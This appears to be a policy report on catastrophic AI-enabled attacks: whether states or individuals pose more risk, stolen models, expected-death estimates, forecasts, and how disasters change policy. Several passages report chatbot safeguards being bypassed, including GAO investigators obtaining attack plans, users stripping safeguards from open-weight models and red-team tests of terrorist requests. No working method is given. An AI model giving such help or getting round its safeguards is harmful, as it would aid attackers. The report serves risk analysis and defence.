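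Some surveys avoid the difficulty by combining the classes. In *Cyber-Biosecurity Risk Perceptions in the Biotech Sector*, respondents ranked "states and proxies used by states" as the type of attacker posing the greatest cyber risk to their industry. A government can't tell from this answer whether to pressure the states or pursue their proxies.

AI could also weaken a sponsor's control over its militia. A sponsor that fears retaliation can restrain its militia by withholding engineers or parts. The weapons cell in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software needed less engineering help. Such a militia is harder to deter through its sponsor, although it may still depend on the sponsor for hardware.

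### Stolen models

A thief who copies a leading AI model's files avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the files online for anyone to download. LLaMA was far too weak to help much with a catastrophic attack, but the leak shows how quickly a restricted model can become public when many people have copies.

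Companies guard their best models more closely, so stealing one would probably require a state's hackers or an insider, and the two may work together. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China.

Whether the theft of a model adds more to the danger from states or from individuals depends on what the thief does with it. A spy agency would probably keep the model secret and use it without the developer's safeguards, which would add to the danger from states. An extortionist or an activist might publish the files, which would give individuals everywhere access to the model. A spy agency could also lose the model, as the NSA lost its EternalBlue exploit, so a government that steals one may end up arming people it fears.

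### Counting expected deaths

We can compare the attackers by multiplying four numbers:

**Expected deaths a year = number of actors × yearly chance that each tries × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths if it succeeds**

All the inputs in this table are invented. The second row for each class changes one of them.

| | Actors | Yearly chance each tries | Chance of success | Deaths if successful | Expected deaths a year |
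|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Individuals, 100 times likelier to succeed | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| States | 10 | 0.05% | 50% | 100,000 | 250 |
| States, 10 times deadlier | 10 | 0.05% | 50% | 1,000,000 | 2,500 |

At first, states account for 25 times as many expected deaths as individuals. If AI made individuals 100 times more likely to succeed and changed nothing else, individuals would overtake states, with 1,000 expected deaths a year to the states' 250. But if AI also made a state's attack ten times deadlier, states would lead again with 2,500, even though individuals would succeed 40 times as often (about once in ten years, compared with about once in 400).

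The table changes a different input for each class because a state that already succeeds half the time can at most double its chance of success. AI might also make governments more willing to try an attack.

Attackers that fit no single class can change the result of the comparison. Suppose 5,000 scientists have access to dangerous pathogens, one in a million of them attempts an attack each year, and half the attempts succeed. These insiders would succeed about once in 400 years, as often as the ten states. Suppose also that 20 state-backed militias each have a 0.5% chance of attempting an attack each year, and that each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and killing 50,000 people. The militias add 250 expected deaths a year. If we count them as states, the table's starting figures give 500 expected deaths a year from states and 10 from individuals. If we count them as non-state groups,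 the figures are 250 from states and 260 from non-state groups and individuals combined.

### The numbers nobody knows

Doubling any one of the formula's four inputs doubles the result, but we know some of them better than others. If each input could be ten times too high or too low, the expected deaths from attacks by individuals, estimated at 10, could be anything from 0.001 to 100,000.

Governments are easy to count, and intelligence agencies have at least some idea which of them have weapons programmes. The number of dangerous individuals is hard to define because it depends on how likely someone must be to attempt an attack before they count as dangerous. We should expect as many attempts from 1,000 people who each have a 1% chance of trying as from 10,000 who each have a 0.1% chance, so the useful figure for individuals is the number of attempts a year. Police know about some failed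 plots, but not about people who gave up before anyone noticed them.

It also matters why there have been so few attempts. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology. It argues that most of the danger comes from bioterrorists, because many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. The reason could also be that hardly anyone wants to. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but only the post's view predicts many more attempts if AI makes the work easier. An increase in failed attempts would be early evidence for that view.

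For states, the chance of trying is the least certain input, and history does little to narrow it. No government has killed 100,000 people in a single attack with a weapon of mass destruction since 1945. But if the true chance of such an attack were 3.7% a year, there would be about a 5% probability of seeing none in 81 years. The table assumes 0.25% a year, but the real figure could be nearly 15 times higher without clearly contradicting the record, and it could also be far lower.

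The death toll is uncertain for every attacker, because a single attack can kill far more or far fewer people than the average. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks by individuals killed 100 people each, and the other one killed a million. The average would be about 10,000, as in the table, but no attack would have a death toll close to that. Almost all the deaths would come from the one largest attack, perhaps the only one that used a contagious pathogen. If individuals could cause such an attack even rarely, they would be a source of very large disasters, and the usual contrast with states would be misleading.

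Rare, very large events dominate the total because death tolls can rise by a much larger factor than probabilities can fall before the probabilities become too small to estimate. These events are also easy to overlook. If individuals are more likely to succeed but attacks by states are deadlier, as in the second row for each, someone who watched the world for 50 years would expect to see five attacks by individuals, killing 50,000 people in total. She would also have an 88% chance of seeing no attack by a state. She might reasonably conclude from experience that individuals were the main danger, although states accounted for more than twice as many expected deaths.

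Carpenter and colleagues borrow a standard model from insurers, the compound Poisson process, in which disasters occur at random and each causes a loss of random size. The expected total loss is the average number of disasters multiplied by the average loss, which is what the four-part formula calculates. They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Estimates based on experience leave out the last two groups. They suggest that one team should write detailed scenarios and a separate team should estimate the probabilities and losses. American insurers already do some of this, since the government has required them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radiological bomb in Atlanta. Such exercises can bring neglected dangers into the calculation, but nobody can judge how likely a scenario is from how vivid it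 is.

### Fewer steps

Some of the uncertainty is about how an attacker's resources affect the chance of success. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether many poorly equipped attackers or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. Their model assumes that powerful attackers are far fewer but more likely to succeed at each step of an attack. Under these assumptions, a powerful attacker is the likely perpetrator of a biological event, but weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

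Simpler, invented figures show why. Suppose that powerful attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time, that there are 10,000 weak attackers for every powerful one, and that every attacker is equally likely to try.

| Steps in the attack | Successes by the powerful attacker, per attempt | Successes by 10,000 weak attackers, one attempt each | More likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
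| 5 | 0.59 | 0.1 | Powerful attacker |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1 | Weak attackers |
| 3 | 0.73 | 10 | Weak attackers |

Removing a single step reverses the answer. This is the best theoretical reason to think AI could move the danger from states to individuals, by performing a step for the attacker or making one unnecessary. But in the model, when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an attacker most. The danger from individuals therefore still depends on whether AI can help them with the manual laboratory work.

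Montague (2023) describes this paper as arguing that weak attackers, as a class, pose most of the danger. But the paper's own summary says that the expected perpetrator would be powerful, and that weak attackers become the more likely perpetrators only as attacks come to need fewer steps. Either way, the model's main result is about who would be responsible for an event, so it ranks attackers by expected deaths only if their attacks are equally deadly.

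### What forecasters expect

Forecasts can supply rough probabilities where no record exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and 35% among the public. Even NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage, would have fallen well short of the financial threshold, but 50 deaths is a low threshold for such a long period.

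Experts also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. Combining the medians gives roughly a 31% chance by then, though medians don't strictly multiply. That implies about 4% a year both before and after 2035. So the typical expert doesn't seem to expect the yearly danger to rise much, which is surprising given how quickly AI is improving.

The survey's 62% covers accidents as well as attacks, so it is not the probability of a catastrophic attack. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate human weaponisation of AI ranked lower. These causes don't match the classes of attacker, since a cyberattack could come from a state, a criminal or an AI agent that no one told to attack.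 The causes are ranked by how often forecasters expected them, so one near the bottom could still account for the most deaths.

The same survey also covered a much larger disaster, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts' median estimate of its probability by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. With eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of 800 million deaths means eight million expected deaths, while a 62% chance of 50 deaths means 31. The smaller event is far more probable, but nearly all the expected harm comes from the larger one, as in the invented example. This estimate also covers disasters that no person intended.

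The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, dealt more directly with biological weapons. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median was 0.3%, or about 3% over ten years. It rose to 1.5%, or about 14% over ten years, if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test described earlier. Counting only 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500. These figures may include epidemics caused by laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

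Most participants thought AI would not do so well on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts implied that they should then adopt the higher estimate. But they might instead have decided that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought, and the later trial in which novices gained little from AI gives that view some support. Their mistake about the timing also shows that their knowledge of biology did not help them predict the pace of AI.

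The study's results on safeguards suggest which attackers the experts had in mind. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk, yet they would hardly hinder a government with its own models and laboratories. The experts apparently thought that nearly all the extra danger in this scenario came from people who depend on commercial suppliers. This result is partly due to the question being about non-experts, and it doesn't show who is responsible for the original 0.3%.

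## When a disaster changes public attitudes

Many people who work on AI expect governments to wait for a disaster before requiring stronger safeguards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of one AI company told him that governments would not step in until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", according to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was that governments never stepped in. Russell told NDTV much the same story, but the remark is second-hand and the executive is unnamed.

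Other executives seem to dread such an event. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* cites a report by The Economist that heads of AI companies fear a catastrophe that would turn the public against their technology. Those who hope for such an event and those who fear it both assume that it would change people's minds.

### Warning shots, focusing events and policy windows

A warning shot is a harmful event that makes people take a larger danger seriously. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes a stricter definition, under which the event must be a global catastrophe and must reduce the risk of human extinction by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. Both definitions include only disasters that make people more concerned, so warning shots raise concern by definition. We need to know how many disasters have this effect.

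The political scientist John Kingdon wrote in 1984 about "focusing events", such as crises and disasters that bring a problem to politicians' attention. Thomas Birkland, who compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, narrowed the term. By his definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

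A cyberattack that cut off a city's water would fit this definition well, but a disease that spread for weeks before anyone suspected an attack would fit it badly, as would an AI model theft that went unnoticed for a year.

Kingdon also explained why attention isn't enough. He thought a law usually changes when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, somebody has already worked out a proposal, and politicians are willing to adopt it. This "policy window" is usually short. A disaster mainly makes people recognise the problem. If nobody has a proposal ready or the governing party dislikes it, the window may close with nothing done.

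A disaster can change public opinion without changing the law. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but do not often lead to new policy. A law can also pass quickly but have little effect, and changes in either opinion or law may fade.

For a large AI-enabled attack to be a turning point, people would have to notice it, blame AI for it and agree on a remedy. Governments would then have to adopt the remedy before something worse happened.

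### How opinion moved after earlier disasters

People would almost certainly notice an attack that killed thousands, but it is less certain that their opinions would change for long. The table shows how American opinion changed around the time of three earlier disasters.

| Disaster and question | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island: approve of building more nuclear power plants | 69% (1977) | 46% (April 1979) | 34% (1986); 57% (2008) |
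| September 11: worried that they or a relative will be a victim of terrorism | 24% (April 2000) | 58% | About 40% from the end of 2001 to the mid-2010s |
| September 11: favour invading Iraq to remove Saddam Hussein | 52% (February 2001) | 74% (November 2001) | 53% (August 2002) |
| COVID-19: have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | 86% (January 2019) | 87% (April 2020) | 73% (October 2023) |

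The nuclear figures come from CBS News polls, run at first with the *New York Times*. The figures on Iraq and the figures on terrorism from before the attacks come from Gallup, and the later terrorism figures come from a Cato Institute paper. The figures on scientists come from the Pew Research Center.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and partly melted. The accident released some radioactive gas but had no measurable effect on anyone's health. A few weeks later, approval of new plants was 23 percentage points lower than in 1977, but nobody can say how much of the fall came before the accident. Approval fell further after Chernobyl in 1986, recovered by 2008 and dropped again, to 43%, after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. On this evidence, a disaster can change public opinion a lot, but the change can reverse over two or three decades.

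Fear of terrorism lasted longer. The Cato Institute found that over 70% of Americans in late 2013 thought another attack with large loss of life was likely soon, just as many as in late 2001. The killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 reassured people for only a few months. The fear persisted even though an American's chance of being killed by a terrorist in the United States after 2001 was about one in 50 million a year, and the government had spent over $1 trillion extra on domestic security.

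But people can keep worrying about a danger without making it a priority. From 2002 onwards, no more than 20% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem, because wars and the economy mattered more to them. A politician who reads that 40% of voters worry about a danger doesn't know how many of them would change their vote over it. People could likewise keep fearing AI while showing little demand for any particular law.

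### Blaming the right thing

The reaction to September 11 also shows that the public can blame a disaster on the wrong people. Al-Qaeda carried out the attacks, and the United States invaded Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda's leaders were living. But the attacks also raised support for invading Iraq, which had no part in them. In a *Washington Post* poll in August 2003, 69% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved.

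President George W. Bush's government justified the March 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly by claiming that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. By June 2004, 54% of Americans told Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake.

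Public anger alone does not explain the Iraq war. By August 2002, support for an invasion had fallen almost to its level before September 11, and it rose again after the government began to argue for war. Congress had already made it American policy in 1998 to support removing Saddam Hussein. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed made his removal seem urgent, and false claims about weapons then connected Iraq to a fear that Americans already had. If an AI-enabled attack frightened people as much, a government could use their fear against a country or group that had nothing to do with the attack.

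A disaster can turn the public against a technology that didn't cause it. British authorities announced in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. Genetic modification had nothing to do with it. Yet over the next three years, opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by at least ten percentage points in many European countries, supermarkets stopped selling them, and national bans amounted to a moratorium across the European Union. AI Impacts lists this as an effect of mad cow disease, but it attributes the same change to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, so we can't tell how much either event contributed. The case suggests that AI could be blamed for a disaster in which it played little part, though it could also escape blame for one in which it was essential.

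Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from an animal market or a laboratory in Wuhan. A market origin would be a reason to control the wildlife trade, and a laboratory origin would be a reason to restrict dangerous experiments. A government could sensibly do both, but people who are sure of one origin have little reason to fight for the other remedy. Proving that a pandemic depended on help from an AI model would be even harder, because the virus might carry no sign of that help and the attacker might have used a model that kept no records.

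### Agreeing on a remedy

A disaster often adds to the number of explanations for a problem. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) withdrew his earlier view that a disaster makes the causes of a problem clearer. After the shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, careless parents, poor school programmes and much else. Congress based its response more on what was possible than on which explanation was best. It mostly supported harsher penalties and paid for school security, which were among the few measures that the Constitution allowed and that could win enough votes.

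The remedies adopted after a disaster also tend to have been proposed before it. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, which gave investigators wider powers, within seven weeks of September 11. Birkland writes that many, if not most, of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. Congress did not create the official commission to investigate the attacks until more than a year after they happened, so it changed the law long before the commission could explain what had gone wrong.

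The Cato Institute thinks that public fear, more than official alarm, drove the new security measures. The history of the Patriot Act fits this view if the public demanded action and left officials to decide what kind. After an AI-enabled attack, whoever had a bill ready would have the advantage. That might be a campaigner for safety testing, an intelligence agency that wanted more surveillance, or a company that wanted to sell the government its AI for defence.

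Three Mile Island also reinforced a trend already under way. The United States had set up a stricter nuclear regulator in 1975, and electricity companies had cancelled many planned reactors before the accident. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whom Birkland quotes, judged that civilian nuclear power in the United States was effectively dead by 1974. The accident was therefore only part of the reason that no company began building a new American nuclear plant for decades afterward.

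People could disagree even about what the accident showed. The nuclear industry told Congress that the accident was a success because the plant's several layers of protection had worked. An AI company could make a similar argument after an attack, for instance by pointing out that its safeguards had blocked most of the attacker's requests.

Japan agreed on a remedy unusually quickly after the sarin attack in Tokyo in March 1995. Making sarin had not itself been a crime. Within five weeks, parliament had passed one law to carry out the chemical weapons treaty, which Japan had signed in 1993, and another that banned making or possessing sarin. In December, parliament gave officials more oversight of religious organisations. A commission refused in 1997 to dissolve Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the attack, but in 1999 parliament passed a law for monitoring groups that had committed indiscriminate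 mass murder. The authorities still use it to watch the cult's successors.

These changes lasted, but they were narrow. Everyone knew who the attackers were and which chemical they had used, and almost no legitimate business needed sarin. By contrast, millions of people use general-purpose AI for ordinary work. A government that copied Japan's approach after an AI-enabled attack would ban a use of AI that was probably already illegal and monitor the group responsible, but it might do almost nothing about the companies that develop AI.

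### Acting in time

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has pointed out that governments can be slow. He said it took 18 years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to agree on a nuclear test ban, Al-Sibai reports in *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years*. Other responses have come much sooner.

| Disaster | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | Japanese ban on making or possessing sarin | 1 month |
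| September 11 attacks, 2001 | USA Patriot Act | 6 weeks |
| Chernobyl accident, 1986 | Treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and on helping after them | 5 months |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act in the United States | 17 months |
| COVID-19, first reported in 2019 | World Health Organization's pandemic agreement | Over 5 years |
| Atomic bombing of Japan, 1945 | Treaty banning most nuclear tests | 18 years |

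Governments could respond quickly when one country could act alone or when an agreement required little of its members. The treaties after Chernobyl required governments to tell their neighbours about accidents that might affect them, but didn't limit anyone's reactors. The Oil Pollution Act was stricter, since it required tankers to have double hulls. The Exxon Valdez spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, but the new hulls were phased in over many years.

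Delay matters more with AI than with oil tankers, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Suppose an attacker uses a closed model and Congress takes 17 months to restrict models with similar abilities. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated for hacking, people could download an equally capable one 10 to 13 months before the law passed. A country that acted quickly might pass a law in time, but an international treaty would probably come too late.

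COVID-19 is the most discouraging case, because governments responded quickly but mostly postponed prevention. DeLeo and colleagues list 11 federal laws that the United States passed in response between March and August 2020, including one that provided $2 trillion in economic relief. The laws paid for treatment, testing and support for businesses, but none was meant to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues were writing during the pandemic, and thought Congress would probably reform the public health system afterwards.

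Some reforms followed the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the next administration left it largely unstaffed. The World Health Organization's members adopted their pandemic agreement in May 2025, without the United States, and postponed the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. That same month President Trump restricted federal money for risky experiments on viruses. His order followed a change of government, and scientists still hadn't agreed on where the virus came from. These reforms are small compared with the scale of the pandemic, which killed about 15 million people in its first two years, by the World Health Organization's estimate.

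### The need to understand the danger first

Critics of the hope that an AI disaster would serve as a warning argue that people learn from an event only what they are already prepared to learn. They expect an unprepared public to be confused by the disaster, blame something else, or get used to such disasters. They think campaigners therefore have to explain the danger beforehand, just as they would if they expected no warning.

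A simple calculation supports the first part of this argument. Suppose two people both think there is a 10% chance that AI has made mass-casualty attacks much easier. Then an attack happens. Anna thought the chance of such an attack was 20% if AI had made it easier and 2% if it hadn't, so she should now be about 53% confident that AI has made attacks much easier (0.02 divided by the sum of 0.02 and 0.018). Ben thinks determined terrorists always find a way and would put the chance at 20% in either case, so he should still be at 10%. Both reasoned correctly, but only Anna has grounds to change her mind, because only she thought an attack was more likely if AI had made it easier.

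Critics also think that a disaster could come too late to be useful, or do so much damage that governments would be less able to control AI. A severe pandemic would take up officials' time and money while data centres kept running. In 2020, Congress postponed nearly everything except COVID-19 legislation, most of its members worked from home from March to June, and the House of Representatives had to vote in small groups. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that losing ordinary contact with each other may have made it harder for members to learn from the crisis. A pandemic might also make AI more popular, if companies used it to design the vaccine.

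Distrust is another obstacle. Americans' confidence in scientists barely changed in the first months of the pandemic but had fallen 14 percentage points by October 2023. After an attack, the experts best able to say whether AI had helped would mostly work for AI companies, intelligence agencies or groups that already wanted stricter rules. Many people would have a reason to disbelieve each of these groups.

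Given these objections, a single, unexpected attack seems an unreliable way to change policy, though disasters sometimes do change it. The Exxon Valdez spill led to a strong law, and Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum that followed Chernobyl. How often disasters change policy is hard to estimate, because people who compile examples tend to remember the ones that changed something. AI Impacts says it studied some of its cases less thoroughly than others, and its list covers only events that people used to argue for a policy.

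If the critics are right about preparation, campaigners have reason to plan for policy windows. Those who have already explained a danger, drafted a bill and found politicians to sponsor it can make use of a disaster. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that windows open more often after several similar events than after one, but Birkland warns that events may stop attracting attention if they become frequent. A few serious AI-enabled attacks close together might therefore change more than either a single attack or a steady series of small ones.

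### Fear without a disaster

Governments sometimes act before anyone has died in large numbers. In March 1985 they signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The discovery helped turn that general promise into the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals responsible without anyone having to identify a particular victim. However, fairly few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. An AI company asked to give up its most capable model has no equally profitable substitute.

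Bird flu is a closer comparison, because the feared event was a pandemic that might never come. The strain that spread in Asia from 2003 infected no more than about 120 people a year, yet American policymakers reconsidered how to organise the response to a health emergency and who should be liable for harm from vaccines. In the statistical model that DeLeo and colleagues fitted to 25 years of data, about eight more human cases in a quarter were associated with a 32% increase in entries about new diseases in the official record of Congress. For COVID-19, 1.7 million more cases were associated with an increase of about 70%. Members of Congress were evidently responding to the possibility of a bird flu pandemic.

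Fear also contributed to the nuclear test ban, which came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Schmidt measured the delay from Hiroshima, which leaves out this more recent crisis and years of protest about radioactive fallout. California and New York passed their laws on catastrophic AI risk without a catastrophic attack to prompt them.

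Fear can make governments compete rather than act cautiously. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It harmed nobody, but many Americans realised that a rocket able to reach orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to their cities. To catch up, Congress created the space agency NASA and approved large sums for science education within a year. A frightening demonstration of another country's AI could similarly lead governments to spend more on powerful models and treat safety rules as a handicap.

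## How a first large AI-enabled attack could happen and how the public might respond

The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* on 15 October 2026. In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that a project has already failed and work backwards to find the causes. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram, helped write the paper. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, by the distributors that pass models on, and by governments might contribute to a terrorist attack. It outlines two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major attack that uses AI for hacking or for biological or chemical weapons.

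Casper explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he and his co-authors count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some AI laws use those figures. The casualty threshold is fairly low. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing may have met it, since it killed three people and injured more than 260. Hackers could reach the financial threshold without hurting anyone. Anyone who applies the definition also has to decide how much AI must have contributed, since an attacker might use a chatbot only for something minor, such as getting directions.

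### Where the attacker gets the model

Casper expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model can leave dangerous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen users' questions and the model's answers, and watch for customers who keep returning to dangerous subjects. Casper thinks these measures are very strong together, though not perfect. They also make the model less useful to honest virologists, because a model that helped them as much as possible would also help someone making a pathogen. On this view, a developer would go wrong by leaving out some of the measures, as Amodei fears his competitors will.

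A government test suggests that the most popular chatbots were not so well protected in the spring of 2026. Investigators from GAO, the audit office of Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first, but the investigators got around the safeguards, and each chatbot produced a viable attack plan in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. Two of the plans were for mass-casualty bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid.

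This doesn't necessarily contradict Casper, because the investigators asked about conventional attacks, while companies have concentrated their strongest filters on biological weapons. A model can therefore have strong safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon but weak ones against helping them plan a bombing. We also can't tell from the test how much better these plans were than ones the investigators could have put together with a search engine. An attacker with a viable plan would still have to build the bomb, and Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, acknowledged in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a chatbot can't go to the shop for an attacker.

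Distributors become important once a developer has released a model's files. Some users remove an open-weight model's safeguards and upload the altered version for others. Casper said anyone could find 15,000 such models on Hugging Face. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 entries on the site that advertised models without safeguards. The counts may differ because the search methods did, and neither measures how many of the models are capable enough to matter.

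Tech Against Terrorism also tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. Three in five failed. Open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones until someone removed their safeguards, and every model altered in this way failed. One Meta model's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. If these results are typical, the main problem with open-weight models is what users can do to them after release. Distributors could reduce that problem by refusing to host altered versions, though users could still exchange them elsewhere. The test measured only whether a model answered, not whether anyone could have acted on the answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists were using the models.

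Casper describes governments' task as making catastrophic incidents rarer and easier to endure. A government could fail to make them rarer by leaving safeguards to each company's judgement, and fail to make them easier to endure by neglecting hospitals, vaccines or the repair of old computer systems. Such neglect would make an attack worse whoever carried it out and whichever model they used.

### Forecasts that events could test

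The table pairs several forecasts Casper made in the interview with evidence that would bear on each. The choice of evidence is this report's inference, not Casper's.

| Casper's expectation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker will use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one | Computer files or company records identify such a model | The decisive help came from a closed model with all the standard safeguards |
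| An open-weight model will match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026 | Similar results when independent testers give the models the same tasks | A clear gap well into 2027 |
| There is a credible risk of a major attack within months, or a year or two | A major attack, or a well-equipped attempt | Several years without a serious attempt |
| Cybersecurity will go through a period of disruption | A sharp rise in costly break-ins after such models spread | Losses that stay on their earlier trend |

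The forecast about open-weight models is the easiest to check because it has a date. It also fits AISI's estimate that these models were four to seven months behind in hacking. But even if it comes true, we will know only that attackers could download such a model, not whether any of them intended to use it to cause a catastrophe.

The forecast about the attacker's model is vague, because after an attack critics could call almost any safeguards poor on the grounds that they had failed. To test the forecast fairly, someone would have to define good safeguards beforehand. The forecast also seems to leave out attackers who steal a closed model's files or work for the company that made it.

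A year or two without a large AI-enabled attack would be only weak evidence against Casper's view of the timing, just as two decades without nuclear terrorism did not refute Allison's forecast of it. The forecast about cybersecurity has a different problem, because losses were already rising fast and a further increase might have happened without better AI. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion lost to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

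Casper is less sure about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less public research on them and there has been no major incident so far. He mentions an attack in India whose perpetrators had asked AI models about poisons such as ricin, though killing 50 people with a poison is much harder than asking about it.

### A conventional attack may come first

The Belfer Center's predictions are about hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that terrorists are more likely to use AI to improve attacks with guns and explosives. They already kill thousands of people a year this way, and many of their attacks fail because of incompetence or bad logistics, problems a chatbot might help them overcome.

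Brobst compares pairs of attacks to show what better planning could do. The Boston bombers killed five people, counting two police officers who died later, while the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168 in 1995. A couple in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 in 2015, and an Islamic State team killed 130 in Paris that year. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics. But the Oklahoma City bombers also had army training, and the Paris attackers had an organisation that supplied people, money and weapons. AI could provide only some of the deadlier attackers' advantages, so the comparison supports the claim that AI could make conventional attacks worse but probably exaggerates by how much.

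Whether a conventional attack comes first depends heavily on what counts as "AI-enabled". If 20 conventional terrorist attacks a year reached the Belfer Center's threshold worldwide, and the attackers used AI in a tenth of them, there would be two conventional attacks involving AI a year. If AI-enabled hacking, biological and chemical attacks on this scale together happened once in ten years on average, there would be about a 95% chance that a conventional attack involving AI came first. If we counted only the conventional attacks that reached the threshold because of AI, and these were one in 20 of those involving AI, they would also happen once in ten years on average, and the chance that one came first would be 50%.

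By the looser standard, the first such attack may already have happened. Juelich writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram had used AI in its everyday operations since 2023. Press reports give conflicting dates for her interviews, which she did in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. In September 2024, militants killed at least 81 people in the Nigerian village of Mafa. Nobody has shown that they used AI to plan the attack, but given how widely Juelich says the group used it, they could have done so without outsiders finding out.

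Juelich says the cases she found have not reached the catastrophic threshold that AI safety experts warn about. She worries more about small gains that add up, such as learning to use captured weapons and to arm drones. CSIS also expects modest gains. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's terrorism journal, is more sceptical and argues that many expected threats are still hypothetical.

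If AI helped terrorists kill 10% more people across a hundred attacks, the public would have trouble noticing because no single attack would stand out, though the extra deaths might outnumber those from one spectacular attack. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals, or an outbreak traced to a laboratory, would be much easier to connect with AI. So even if Brobst is right about what will happen first, a less likely kind of attack could be the first to change people's minds about AI.

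### American opinion in 2026

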